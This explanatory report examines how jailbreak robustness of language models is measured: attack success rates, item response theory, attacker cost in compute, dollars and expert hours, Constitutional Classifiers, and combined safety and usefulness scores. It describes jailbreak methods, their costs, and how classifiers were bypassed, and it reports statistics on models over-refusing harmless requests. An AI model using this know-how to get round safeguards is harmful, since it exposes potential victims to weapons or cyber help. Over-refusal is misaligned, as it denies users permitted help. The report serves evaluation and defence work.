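Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken comparing ASRs based on different numbers of tries to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, which would be unfair however many patients took part.

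Several of the figures above don't meet the first condition. The 2.8% in Gray Swan's competition is a share of messages, the 2.72% for Claude Fable 5 is a share of attempts, and the 18.65% from MLCommons is a share of single replies. The harmful requests and the rules for what counts as a success also differ, so we can't use these figures to tell which of the tested models is safest.

Using the same attacks on every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. MLCommons used one of its eight models, Qwen 2.5 7B, to help choose the settings for its attacks and to generate one of them. Maple and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the model's Resilience Gap. A fixed set of attacks can also favour a model whose developer has prepared for them. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to show how misleading such results can be.

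A deployer comparing two suppliers should ask both to test with the same requests, number of tries and rule for success, and to put equal effort into attacking each system.

### Separating robustness from the difficulty of the prompts

Two models tested on different prompts may get different scores only because one set was harder. Item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions, can help with this. In its simplest form, the chance of a safe reply is

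P(safe) = σ(θ − β)

where θ is the model's robustness, β is the difficulty of the prompt, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose model A has θ = 2 and faces prompts with β = 1, so it replies safely 73% of the time. Model B has θ = 3 but faces harder prompts with β = 3, so it replies safely only 50% of the time. A scores higher, but B is more robust and would reply safely to 88% of A's prompts. To estimate θ and β separately, a tester needs to give both models enough of the same prompts, or have other information that puts the models on the same scale.

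Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, extended this model to prompts in ten languages:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here α measures how sharply a prompt separates robust models from weak ones, and δ adjusts a model's robustness for the language. γ is the language's general difficulty, and τ is any extra difficulty that one prompt has in that language. English is the reference language, so its δ, γ and τ are zero.

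The study tested 61 configurations of 16 base models. Each configuration received 3,150 prompts ten times, giving about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged the responses, and in a sample of 300 it agreed with human evaluators on whether a response was safe 93.2% to 96.6% of the time. Many of the configurations had jailbreak rates below 5%, so the judge's mistakes could be as large as the differences between those configurations.

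Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, the language in which safeguards are usually expected to work best. Across the Grok configurations, for example, the jailbreak rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Some of the prompts with high τ were badly translated. In an overall ASR, those translation errors would have appeared as differences in safety.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model's predictions by measuring how often it rated a randomly chosen safe reply as more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. It did so 94.0% of the time, and 87.5% of the time for a language it hadn't been trained on.

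This approach assumes that a single value of θ can describe a model's robustness. Zhang and colleagues found good support for this assumption in their main dataset, but only borderline evidence in a second one. For HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues found that three separate abilities predicted models' results better than one did. The three were for direct requests, requests in longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text. Two models with the same HarmBench score may therefore have different weaknesses.

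*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight benchmarks and found that one factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three factors together explained 77%. Models with higher HarmBench scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests. A single score (θ) seems reasonable for similar prompts, but not as a measure of safety in general.

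Item response theory can also reduce the number of prompts a test needs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose each new prompt according to the model's earlier replies, and could estimate several full benchmark scores from about ten prompts each. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* reports that the method can separate models whose ordinary scores are close to the maximum.

However, exam designers usually have data from thousands of students, while AI benchmarks often have many more prompts than models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations under 18,000 conditions and found that methods able to handle large benchmarks can rank models unreliably when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly spread. Zhang and colleagues' 61 configurations came from only 16 base models, so a small difference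 in θ is a weak reason to choose one configuration over another.

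## Can the attacker's cost serve as the score?

Suppose an attacker gets ten tries at each request. If the attack always succeeds on the first try against one language model and on the tenth against another, both models have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

In computer security, the work factor measures how much effort an attack takes. An attacker could in principle read an encrypted message by trying every possible key, but with good encryption this would take far more computation than anyone could carry out. For a language model, the work factor is the effort an attacker needs to get harmful help from the model despite its safeguards. Researchers have measured it in computation, money and hours of expert work.

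### Computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure an attack by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, known as FLOPs. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and needs about

FLOPs = 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the FLOPs for the target model, any second model that helps the attacker, any gradients, and the judge that decides whether each try worked. For example, a model with 4 billion parameters uses about 2 trillion FLOPs (2 TFLOPs) to write a 250-token reply.

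They then draw a risk-compute curve. For each limit on the number of tries, it plots the share of requests the attacker got answered against the average computation spent per request. Suppose every try costs 10 TFLOPs, and an attacker works on four requests. One succeeds on the first try, one on the second, one on the fourth, and one never does. The curve has these points:

| Tries allowed | Requests answered | Average computation per request |
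|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10 TFLOPs |
| 2 | 50% | 17.5 TFLOPs |
| 4 | 75% | 27.5 TFLOPs |

With two tries allowed, the average is below 20 because the attacker stops working on a request once it succeeds.

Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise the curve with two numbers. Compute to 50% risk is the average computation at which the attacker first gets half the requests answered, which is 17.5 TFLOPs in the example. It is infinite if the attack never gets that far. Average efficiency is meant to show how much risk the attacker gains per unit of computation. Its formula divides the area under the curve by the largest amount of computation, which gives 37.5% in the example if the curve starts at zero. The published values are per TFLOP, so they seem to have been divided by computation twice, which would give about 0.014.

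A weak attack can have a high average efficiency if it uses little compute. One attack, built on a small model and then used on an 8-billion-parameter model, succeeded on only 15% of requests but had an efficiency of 0.0049 per TFLOP. The same type of attack, run directly on a 3-billion-parameter model, succeeded on 81% of requests but had a lower efficiency, 0.0033 per TFLOP. A deployer would usually worry more about the second attack.

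### What safety training did to the cost

The study covered ten models with downloadable weights and at most 8 billion parameters. One comparison was between Qwen3-4B and a version of it with extra safety training:

| Type of attack | Compute to 50% risk, original | Compute to 50% risk, safety-trained | ASR in ten tries, original | ASR in ten tries, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second model rewrites the request | 31.3 TFLOPs | 44.8 TFLOPs | 98% | 75% |
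| Ready-made templates | 21.2 TFLOPs | 24.5 TFLOPs | 86% | 83% |
| Gradient-based | Never reached | 189.0 TFLOPs | 36% | 67% |

Safety training raised the cost of the rewriting attack by 43% but let the gradient-based attack reach 50% for the first time. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, while gradient-based attacks often produce text unlike the training examples.

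An attacker can choose the attack that needs the least compute, so the lowest figure in each column matters most. Safety training raised that minimum by only 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs. The gradient-based attack still needs more than seven times as much compute as the templates, so it matters mainly if the deployer finds a way to block the attacks that need less.

None of these amounts of compute would deter an attacker. A full run of the rewriting or template attack on 200 requests took between half an hour and an hour on one graphics card, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. The absolute figures are also doubtful. The study's judge has 8 billion parameters and typically processes about 2,000 tokens, so by the formula above it uses 32 TFLOPs each time. That is more than some of the totals in the table, so the table is better for comparing models than for estimating how much compute an attack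 would need.

Attack compute can mislead even in comparisons between models of different sizes. The compute needed to reach 50% risk under the gradient-based attack rose 20-fold from the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model in the study. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters and needs about 15 times as much compute per token, so most of the increase comes from running a bigger model, not from better safeguards. Under the template attack, compute rose only 2.8-fold, and the attack success rate fell only from 99% to 94%.

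An average over all kinds of harm can also hide weak spots. Under the template attack, breaking the safety-trained model cost about five times as much for harassment as for cybercrime.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

An attacker doesn't pay directly for a hosted model's computation, because the provider charges by the token. FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI research organisation, therefore estimates the attacker's cost in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) look for universal jailbreaks, meaning single jailbreaks that work on at least 75% of harmful requests in a domain.

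The test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from publicly known methods and a few of their own. They combined methods at random for 1,000 of the candidates, and an experienced tester chose the combinations for the other 500. To save money, they first tried every candidate on a few requests and ran only the promising ones on the full set.

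These are the results for the four main models in July 2026:

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random candidates | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert candidates | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per jailbreak found, random search | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |
| Cost to a sequential attacker: chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
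| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

The average cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5, a total of about $3,650 produced 63 universal jailbreaks, an average of $58 each. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost to a sequential attacker, who tests candidates one at a time and stops when one proves universal.

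The average cost and the sequential attacker's cost are easy to confuse. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, which is an average cost. The sequential attacker's cost is $206. The post also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, but the full report found no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

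Both measures are based on random search, but skill made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. A skilled attacker would probably need far fewer tries than these prices are based on, though the prices don't include the cost of the skill.

### How FAR.AI calculates the price

The sequential attacker tests each candidate on eight requests and discards it if it works on fewer than half. Candidates that pass need a longer test to confirm that they are universal. The estimated cost is roughly

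price per try × tries per candidate × candidates tested before one succeeds

Suppose each try costs 2 cents and a full confirmation takes 103 tries, including a first screen of eight that 10% of candidates pass. The average is then 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 tries per candidate. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the attacker expects to test 50 candidates to find one.

The calculation also adjusts for near-duplicates. Ten working jailbreaks that are variations on one idea expose the model less than ten different ones, so Timm and colleagues raise the cost when the successes share many components. If this adjustment doubles the number of candidates in the example to 100, the cost is $0.02 × 17.5 × 100 = $35. An attacker who skipped the screen and ran all 103 tries on every candidate would pay about $206.

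The 103 comes from a statistical test meant to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The test should accept the weaker one no more than 5% of the time and the stronger one at least 80% of the time, which requires

((1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10)² ≈ 102.6 tries

Each domain has only 72 requests, so the 103 tries are hypothetical. Timm and colleagues use each candidate's measured success rate to estimate its chance of passing.

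The dollar figures depend heavily on choices like these. Without the first screen, the estimate for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the cyber domain rises from $581 to about $6,200. Raising the universality threshold lowers the estimate, partly because the formula then requires fewer tries to confirm a jailbreak (only 25 at a threshold of 90%). Real attackers shouldn't expect to pay less for a more reliable jailbreak, so prices are comparable only when the testers used the same settings.

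The ranking of models by the cost of breaking them is more stable than the cost itself. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break under every setting Timm and colleagues tried, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the cost also depends on what the provider charges. If a provider halved its price per token, its model would cost half as much to break, with the same safeguards. A deployer should therefore ask for the number of tries as well as the cost.

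### What does "over $14,200" mean?

No candidate was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the formula would give an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead use the rule of three, which gives an upper limit of about one universal jailbreak per 333 candidates when none of 1,000 succeeds. They calculate a minimum cost from that rate.

If a universal jailbreak exists among candidates of this kind, an attacker who searches for it in this way should expect to spend at least $14,200. If none exists, this search will never succeed, however much the attacker spends. In either case, a different kind of attack might be cheaper.

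The same figure appears for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so it marks the limit of what the test could measure. It can't show which of the models that reached the limit is hardest to break.

This limit is least informative about the strongest models. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because running them on so many candidates and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. At an assumed $100 an hour, three 40-hour weeks would cost $12,000, which is less than the supposed minimum.

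The price also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. It counts only the charge for using the model, not the work of building the tools or the cost of replacing accounts that the provider closes. Gleave thinks account bans do little at present because people can buy access from resellers, and he suggests requiring a minimum deposit for each new account. A deposit would make attacks more expensive without changing the model's answers, but FAR.AI's price wouldn't include the increase.

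### Jailbreaks the evaluator missed

An automated evaluator judged whether each reply gave relevant and detailed harmful help. Timm and colleagues compared its judgements with human labels on 600 replies and found that it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would appear to work on about 73%, just below the 75% threshold.

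In biology the evaluator missed 33%, so even a jailbreak that always worked would appear to work only about 67% of the time. The miss rate must be lower for some jailbreaks, since ten of the expert's candidates passed the threshold in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of good safeguards than it seems.

Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models, because the miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 were similar, at 24.7% and 23.0%. But they had no such evidence for the strongest models, because the 200 replies they checked from older Claude and GPT models contained no successful jailbreaks for the evaluator to miss.

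### A minimum standard

FAR.AI also uses the test to define a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires a model to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found jailbreak of the tested kinds reliably gets practical help with these five types of harm. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every candidate jailbreak, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet the standard.

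Failing the standard is more informative than passing it. Timm and colleagues stress that a model that passes may still be insecure, because the standard omits many attacks and types of harm. If a model fails, attackers can break it with methods that other companies already defend against. Deployers can therefore use the standard to rule models out.

A newer version of a model doesn't necessarily do better. Grok 4.5 had none of the biological jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had as many jailbreaks or more in each of the other domains. FAR.AI plans to add new models as companies release them and to raise the standard as attacks improve. The July results don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon, both of which Gray Swan tested in November.

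### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has scored defences by the time its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The main example in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's testing team, is a pair of models released six months apart. The older one took about 10 minutes to break and the newer one took more than seven hours.

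One model took about five hours to break for a narrow set of biological requests, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Between providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the improvements mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly more robust. A deployer shouldn't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to break.

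Expert time, which Davies calls a rough measure, covers something that the price of tokens leaves out, but it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. The team broke the older model quickly because it used a public attack it already knew. A team without that knowledge might have needed much longer, and the same team might break the newer model in minutes now that it has found an attack that works.

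A single time is also an imprecise estimate of the average. Suppose the experts have the same chance of success in every minute they work. One success after seven hours is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 2.3 to 136 hours, at 90% confidence. The gap between the two models is harder to explain by luck. If they had the same average, there would be a less than 5% chance of one taking at least 42 times as long as the other. A supplier who quotes hours should say how many people tried, what they knew beforehand and how long each of them took.

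### When does a higher cost deter attackers?

A cost deters an attacker only if it exceeds what they expect to gain. Suppose a criminal needs a $14,200 jailbreak for an extortion scheme that would bring in $50,000 if it worked. With a 50% chance of success, the expected gain is $25,000 and the jailbreak is worth buying. With a 20% chance, the expected gain is $10,000, which is less than the jailbreak costs. An attacker who wants to cause harm rather than make money may not make this comparison.

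The attacker's gain also depends on whether the jailbroken model gives good answers. Nikolić, Tramèr and colleagues tested this with models trained to refuse mathematics questions, whose answers are easy to check, and found that accuracy fell by up to 92% after a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic later found that this loss largely disappears in newer, more capable models, and Gleave concludes that nobody should rely on the loss for safety. Timm and colleagues checked whether replies were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct, so their prices are for answers that may be wrong.

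Reusing a jailbreak can cost very little even if finding it was expensive. If one person spends $14,200 on a universal jailbreak and shares it with 999 others, the average cost is $14.20 per person, and the other 999 pay nothing. Gleave compares jailbreaks of the strongest models to zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers know about before the developer can fix them. Someone who has one may prefer to keep it secret or sell it. The cost of finding a jailbreak is therefore a poor guide to how many people will use it, because that also depends on whether the finder shares it and how quickly the provider notices and blocks it.

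The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). Under such a system, a jailbreak that took months to find could still get a severe grade if anyone could use it.

Costs can also fall after a test, as tokens get cheaper and attackers automate more of the work. Davies said in late 2025 that every advance by defenders had led his team to develop more sophisticated attacks, and that his team had broken every model it tested. Gleave, who spent most of a decade doubting that anyone could solve this problem, now thinks defenders have the advantage against people seeking detailed harmful help. Such an attack works only if the model understands the request and writes a long, coherent answer without any monitor noticing. The two views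 are compatible, because safeguards can become much more expensive to break without becoming unbreakable. Because costs can change, a cost measured in July 2026 will need to be measured again, as robust accuracy does when someone finds a better attack.

Finally, an attacker can switch to a model that is easier to break. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested a model whose weights anyone can download. It complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% under attack. Gleave says that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading model of this kind. If such a model can give equally useful help, making another model harder to break mostly changes which model the attacker uses. That may protect the deployer's reputation, but it does little to protect potential victims.

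The cost of breaking a deployer's own system matters more when that system offers something the attacker can't get elsewhere, such as access to customers' records or the power to issue refunds, because switching to another model wouldn't help the attacker. FAR.AI's prices don't measure that cost, because its test sent chat messages directly to the models and gave them no tools.

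## Can protection and usefulness be combined in one number?

A safeguard can make jailbreaks expensive and still not be worth deploying, because the price per jailbreak doesn't include the defence's downsides for its owner. For an image classifier, the main downside is usually lower accuracy on unattacked images.

Suppose a classifier can tell birds from lorries by texture or by outline. If it relies on texture, its clean accuracy is 95%, but its robust accuracy is zero because a small perturbation can always reverse the texture clue. Relying on outline gives it only 85% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is also 85% because no permitted perturbation affects the outline. Adversarial training pushes a model towards clues like the outline, which in this example lowers clean accuracy by ten points. Researchers call this the accuracy-robustness trade-off.

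The loss of clean accuracy tends to grow with the size of the perturbations used in training, as it did in Kang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments. Extra training data can offset this loss, and has helped the best RobustBench models improve in both clean and robust accuracy.

Safeguards make language models refuse some harmless requests, and they add computation and delay. Someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program should get an answer, but a crude filter may block the request because it contains the word "kill". Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a test of 450 prompts that pairs such harmless requests with unsafe lookalikes, and lists the test as saturated. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a version of a similar test with 150 harmless but sensitive prompts and 150 toxic ones. A program checks the replies for typical refusal phrases, so it may miss a polite evasion.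 With 150 harmless prompts, a measured over-refusal rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way.

### What Constitutional Classifiers cost

Anthropic has published figures on protection, refusals and computation for its Constitutional Classifiers. To build them, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content, used language models to generate examples of both, and trained two classifiers on the examples. One classifier checks the user's message, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through, so users don't have to wait for a check of the finished reply.

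They first built a prototype and paid people to attack it. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak that would work on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In their 113 reports, no one got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to deploy.

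An improved system, trained to block only chemical weapons content, was much less restrictive. Its classifiers cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. They increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai, and computation by 23.7%.

The thousands of hours of human attacks tested the prototype, but the low refusal rate comes from the later system, so quoting the two together describes a defence that nobody tested. The refusal rate also depends on what the classifiers are supposed to block. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the wider range of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic. An average over all traffic can also understate the effect on some users. For example, the chemical weapons classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for people asking about chemistry.

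Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the computation by more than 95%. Attackers had learned to exploit the earlier output classifier because it read replies without the questions, so the newer systems read both together. In the final version, a simple probe monitors every conversation using numbers the guarded model has already calculated, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier.

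This table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets at least six of eight target questions answered, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computation, compared with the last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
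| One classifier for questions and replies | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The computation percentages are relative to the older classifiers, not to the model they protect. If the last generation added about 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, as the 2025 system did, the newest would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the two older systems weren't identical.

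Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. But the last-generation system in their comparison had a rate of only 0.073%, so the new design seems to account for little of that improvement.

The evidence that the newest system is more robust is also fairly weak. If it were as vulnerable per attempt as the last generation, testers would have had about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

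### The harmonic mean

A model that refuses everything would come first in any ranking based only on how rarely models give harmful replies. Evaluators therefore usually combine a measure of protection with a measure of usefulness.

Yeke, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJailBench*, do this for AI models that control robots and vehicles. Each picture of a scene comes with a harmful command and a harmless one, such as smashing a bottle on a counter or putting it away in a drawer. Security is one minus the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over four attacks, and utility is the share of harmless commands the model accepts. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

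score = 2 × security × utility / (security + utility)

A model that refuses everything has a security of 1 and a utility of 0, so its combined score is 0. An ordinary average would give it 0.5. However, utility is based only on whether the model replies "okay" or "deny", so a robot that agrees to put a bottle away and then drops it would still get full marks.

A combined score can help a buyer shorten a list of dozens of models. Someone who balances protection and usefulness by eye is also weighting them, perhaps differently each time, but a published formula lets other people see the weights and disagree with them.

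### How the weights decide the ranking

If one defence has both higher security and higher utility, any sensible formula will rank it higher. The choice of formula matters when each defence is better on one measure, such as when defence A has a security of 0.95 and a utility of 0.70, while defence B has 0.80 and 0.90.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Ordinary average | 0.825 | 0.85 |
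| Average with 80% of the weight on security | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Harmonic mean with 80% of the weight on security | 0.89 | 0.82 |

B scores higher with equal weights, and A scores higher when security has 80% of the weight, whichever type of mean the tester uses. With the ordinary average, A moves ahead of B when security has more than about 57% of the weight.

An average with 80% of the weight on security treats one point of security as worth four points of utility. With a harmonic mean, the relative value of security and utility depends on their scores. If the two have equal weights, a small gain in security is worth (utility/security)² times as much as the same gain in utility. For A, that is (0.70/0.95)², or about 0.54, so a point of utility is worth almost two points of security, simply because A's utility is the lower score. This weighting might suit a homework tutor, but probably not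 a model that could help someone make a weapon.

Scale AI's *Fortress* describes FORTRESS, a benchmark that scores risk and over-refusal separately. Its public set has 500 harmful prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, each paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. For every harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a reply contains information an attacker could use. Three AI judges answer the questions by majority vote. The average risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers, and the over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts the model refuses.

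An average risk score of 25 could mean that every reply contained a quarter of the harmful information, or that a quarter of the replies contained all of it. The second would usually be much more dangerous, so a deployer should check how the scores for individual replies are distributed.

The table below uses results from September 2025, so the models are old. The last three columns combine the two scores after subtracting each from 100. The bottom row is an imaginary model.

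| Model | Average risk | Over-refusal | Harmonic mean | Average, 80% on security | Average, 90% on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 86.2 |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4 | 88.1 | 85.7 | 84.8 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.8 | 1.9 | 85.2 | 79.8 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5 | 40.7 | 40.4 | 33.0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 80.0 | 90.0 |

Scale AI ranks models by risk alone and puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 joint first, because the difference in their risk is within the margin of error. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses almost three times as many harmless prompts as o3. In a weighted average of security and usefulness, it scores higher than o3 only if security has more than about 82% of the weight.

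Weighted averages can overrate the model in the bottom row, which refuses everything. With 80% of the weight on security, it would beat Claude 4 Opus, and with 90% it would beat every other model in the table. A harmonic mean gives it a score of zero as long as utility has any weight.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index from a company that compares AI models. The index combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, using a mean that gives more weight to refusals. It has five component tests:

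- FORTRESS-AA
- CyberSecEval-AA
- Iris Safety-AA
- OR-Bench-AA
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques

The first four are based on public tests, and Artificial Analysis developed the fifth. The company says it gives refusals extra weight because the index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. The index leaves out subjects such as bias and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. A deployer whose customers ask about medicines or network security may need a different weight, and can apply one to the two underlying rates.

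The index also tests different kinds of system, because Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without any safety classifiers. Testing open models this way is a reasonable simulation of an attacker, who can download a model and run it without filters, but it may underestimate the protection of a company's service that uses an open model behind a good filter.

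### What an average over attacks can hide

RoboJailBench averages security over attacks before combining it with utility. This table shows its results for a Gemini robotics model on 100 driving scenes, with and without a defence called RoboGuard. The last row is recalculated using only the most successful attack.

| | No defence | RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, conceptual deception | 98% | 98% |
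| ASR, contextual jailbreak | 1% | 1% |
| ASR, safety misalignment | 1% | 1% |
| ASR, RoboPAIR | 70% | 46% |
| Security | 57.5% | 63.5% |
| Utility | 98% | 100% |
| Harmonic mean | 72.5% | 77.7% |
| Harmonic mean, most successful attack only | 3.9% | 3.9% |

RoboGuard raises the score by five points, but an attacker who uses conceptual deception succeeds as often as before. The average can also rise without any change to the defence. If the tester added four attacks that never worked, RoboGuard's security would go up to 81.75% and its combined score to 90%.

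HiveTrace, which publishes a leaderboard of filters for language models, uses a harmonic mean at two stages. For each dataset, it combines the share of safe content the filter lets through with the share of harmful content it catches. It then takes the harmonic mean across related datasets, so a good result on easy ones can't make up for a very poor result elsewhere. The same method would give a security of about 7% on RoboGuard's four attacks. Adding the four useless attacks would still raise this to about 14%, so the method reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

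AURORA, the tool for testing models on tabular data, calculates both an average and a worst case. Silva and colleagues define its robustness score as

100 − (adjusted ASR + adjusted misclassification rate + attack deterioration)/3

Here the ASR covers only attacks that aim for a chosen class, and the misclassification rate is the share of predictions that an attack changes. AURORA adjusts both to give unrealistic data less weight. Attack deterioration is the percentage of clean accuracy lost. The result falls into one of five levels:

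| Score | Level |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | Not robust |
| 21–40 | Weakly robust |
| 41–60 | Moderately robust |
| 61–80 | Robust |
| 81–100 | Very robust |

Silva and colleagues tested a network intrusion detector with a clean accuracy of 99.3%. The most effective attack, A2PM, had an attack success rate of 84.53%, a misclassification rate of 89.2% and a deterioration of 88.62%, which give the detector a worst-case score of 13 ("not robust"). Averaged over all four attack methods, its score was 65 ("robust"). One of the methods failed on every sample, and leaving it out would lower the average to about 54 ("moderately robust").

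Unrealistic attacks can also make the score too high. When Silva and colleagues used attacks that ignored the rules for tabular data, AURORA gave the altered records so little weight that the detector scored 83 on average and 73 in the worst case. They warn that users could misjudge a model by testing it this way.

AURORA's score also doesn't measure usefulness. A detector that labels all traffic "harmless" never changes its output, so it would score 100, or "very robust", without detecting anything. Two of the score's three parts largely measure the same thing, since an accurate model loses accuracy whenever an attack changes its predictions. For A2PM, the two differ by less than one point.

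Averages over repeated tries can be misleading too. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, gave 15 open-weight models each of 735 dangerous requests five times, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026). On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs, but they complied with 28.8% of requests at least once in five tries. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash, the least safe of the 15, the figures were 44.2% and 68.3%.

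The worst case suits cases where the attacker can choose the method, but it can depend on a single result. Testers who try more attacks also tend to find a lower score, so two defences can be compared fairly only if they faced the same attacks. The worst case may also be too pessimistic if the most effective attack needs access that real attackers don't have. Silva and colleagues recommend the worst case for high-risk uses and offer the average as a general assessment.

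### Comparing defences without a combined score

A deployer can often rule out some defences before choosing any weights. One defence dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The defences that no other dominates form the Pareto frontier.

Among the four versions of Constitutional Classifiers, the one that combines a probe with a classifier used less computation, had fewer vulnerabilities and refused less traffic than the previous generation. The version that runs two classifiers in sequence beat the single classifier on all three measures, though by very little on vulnerabilities and refusals. A deployer can therefore reject the previous generation and the single classifier without a formula, and compare only the other two. Of those, the probe and classifier version needs an eighth of the computation and had fewer vulnerabilities per attempt,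 but it refuses slightly more traffic.

The frontier can still include many models. Eight of the 26 models in Scale AI's September 2025 ranking are on it, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to DeepSeek R1. Claude Sonnet 4 is there only because its over-refusal score is 0.01 points lower than o1's, a difference far too small to trust. DeepSeek R1 is there despite its very high risk score because it refused the fewest harmless prompts. A deployer therefore also needs minimum standards.

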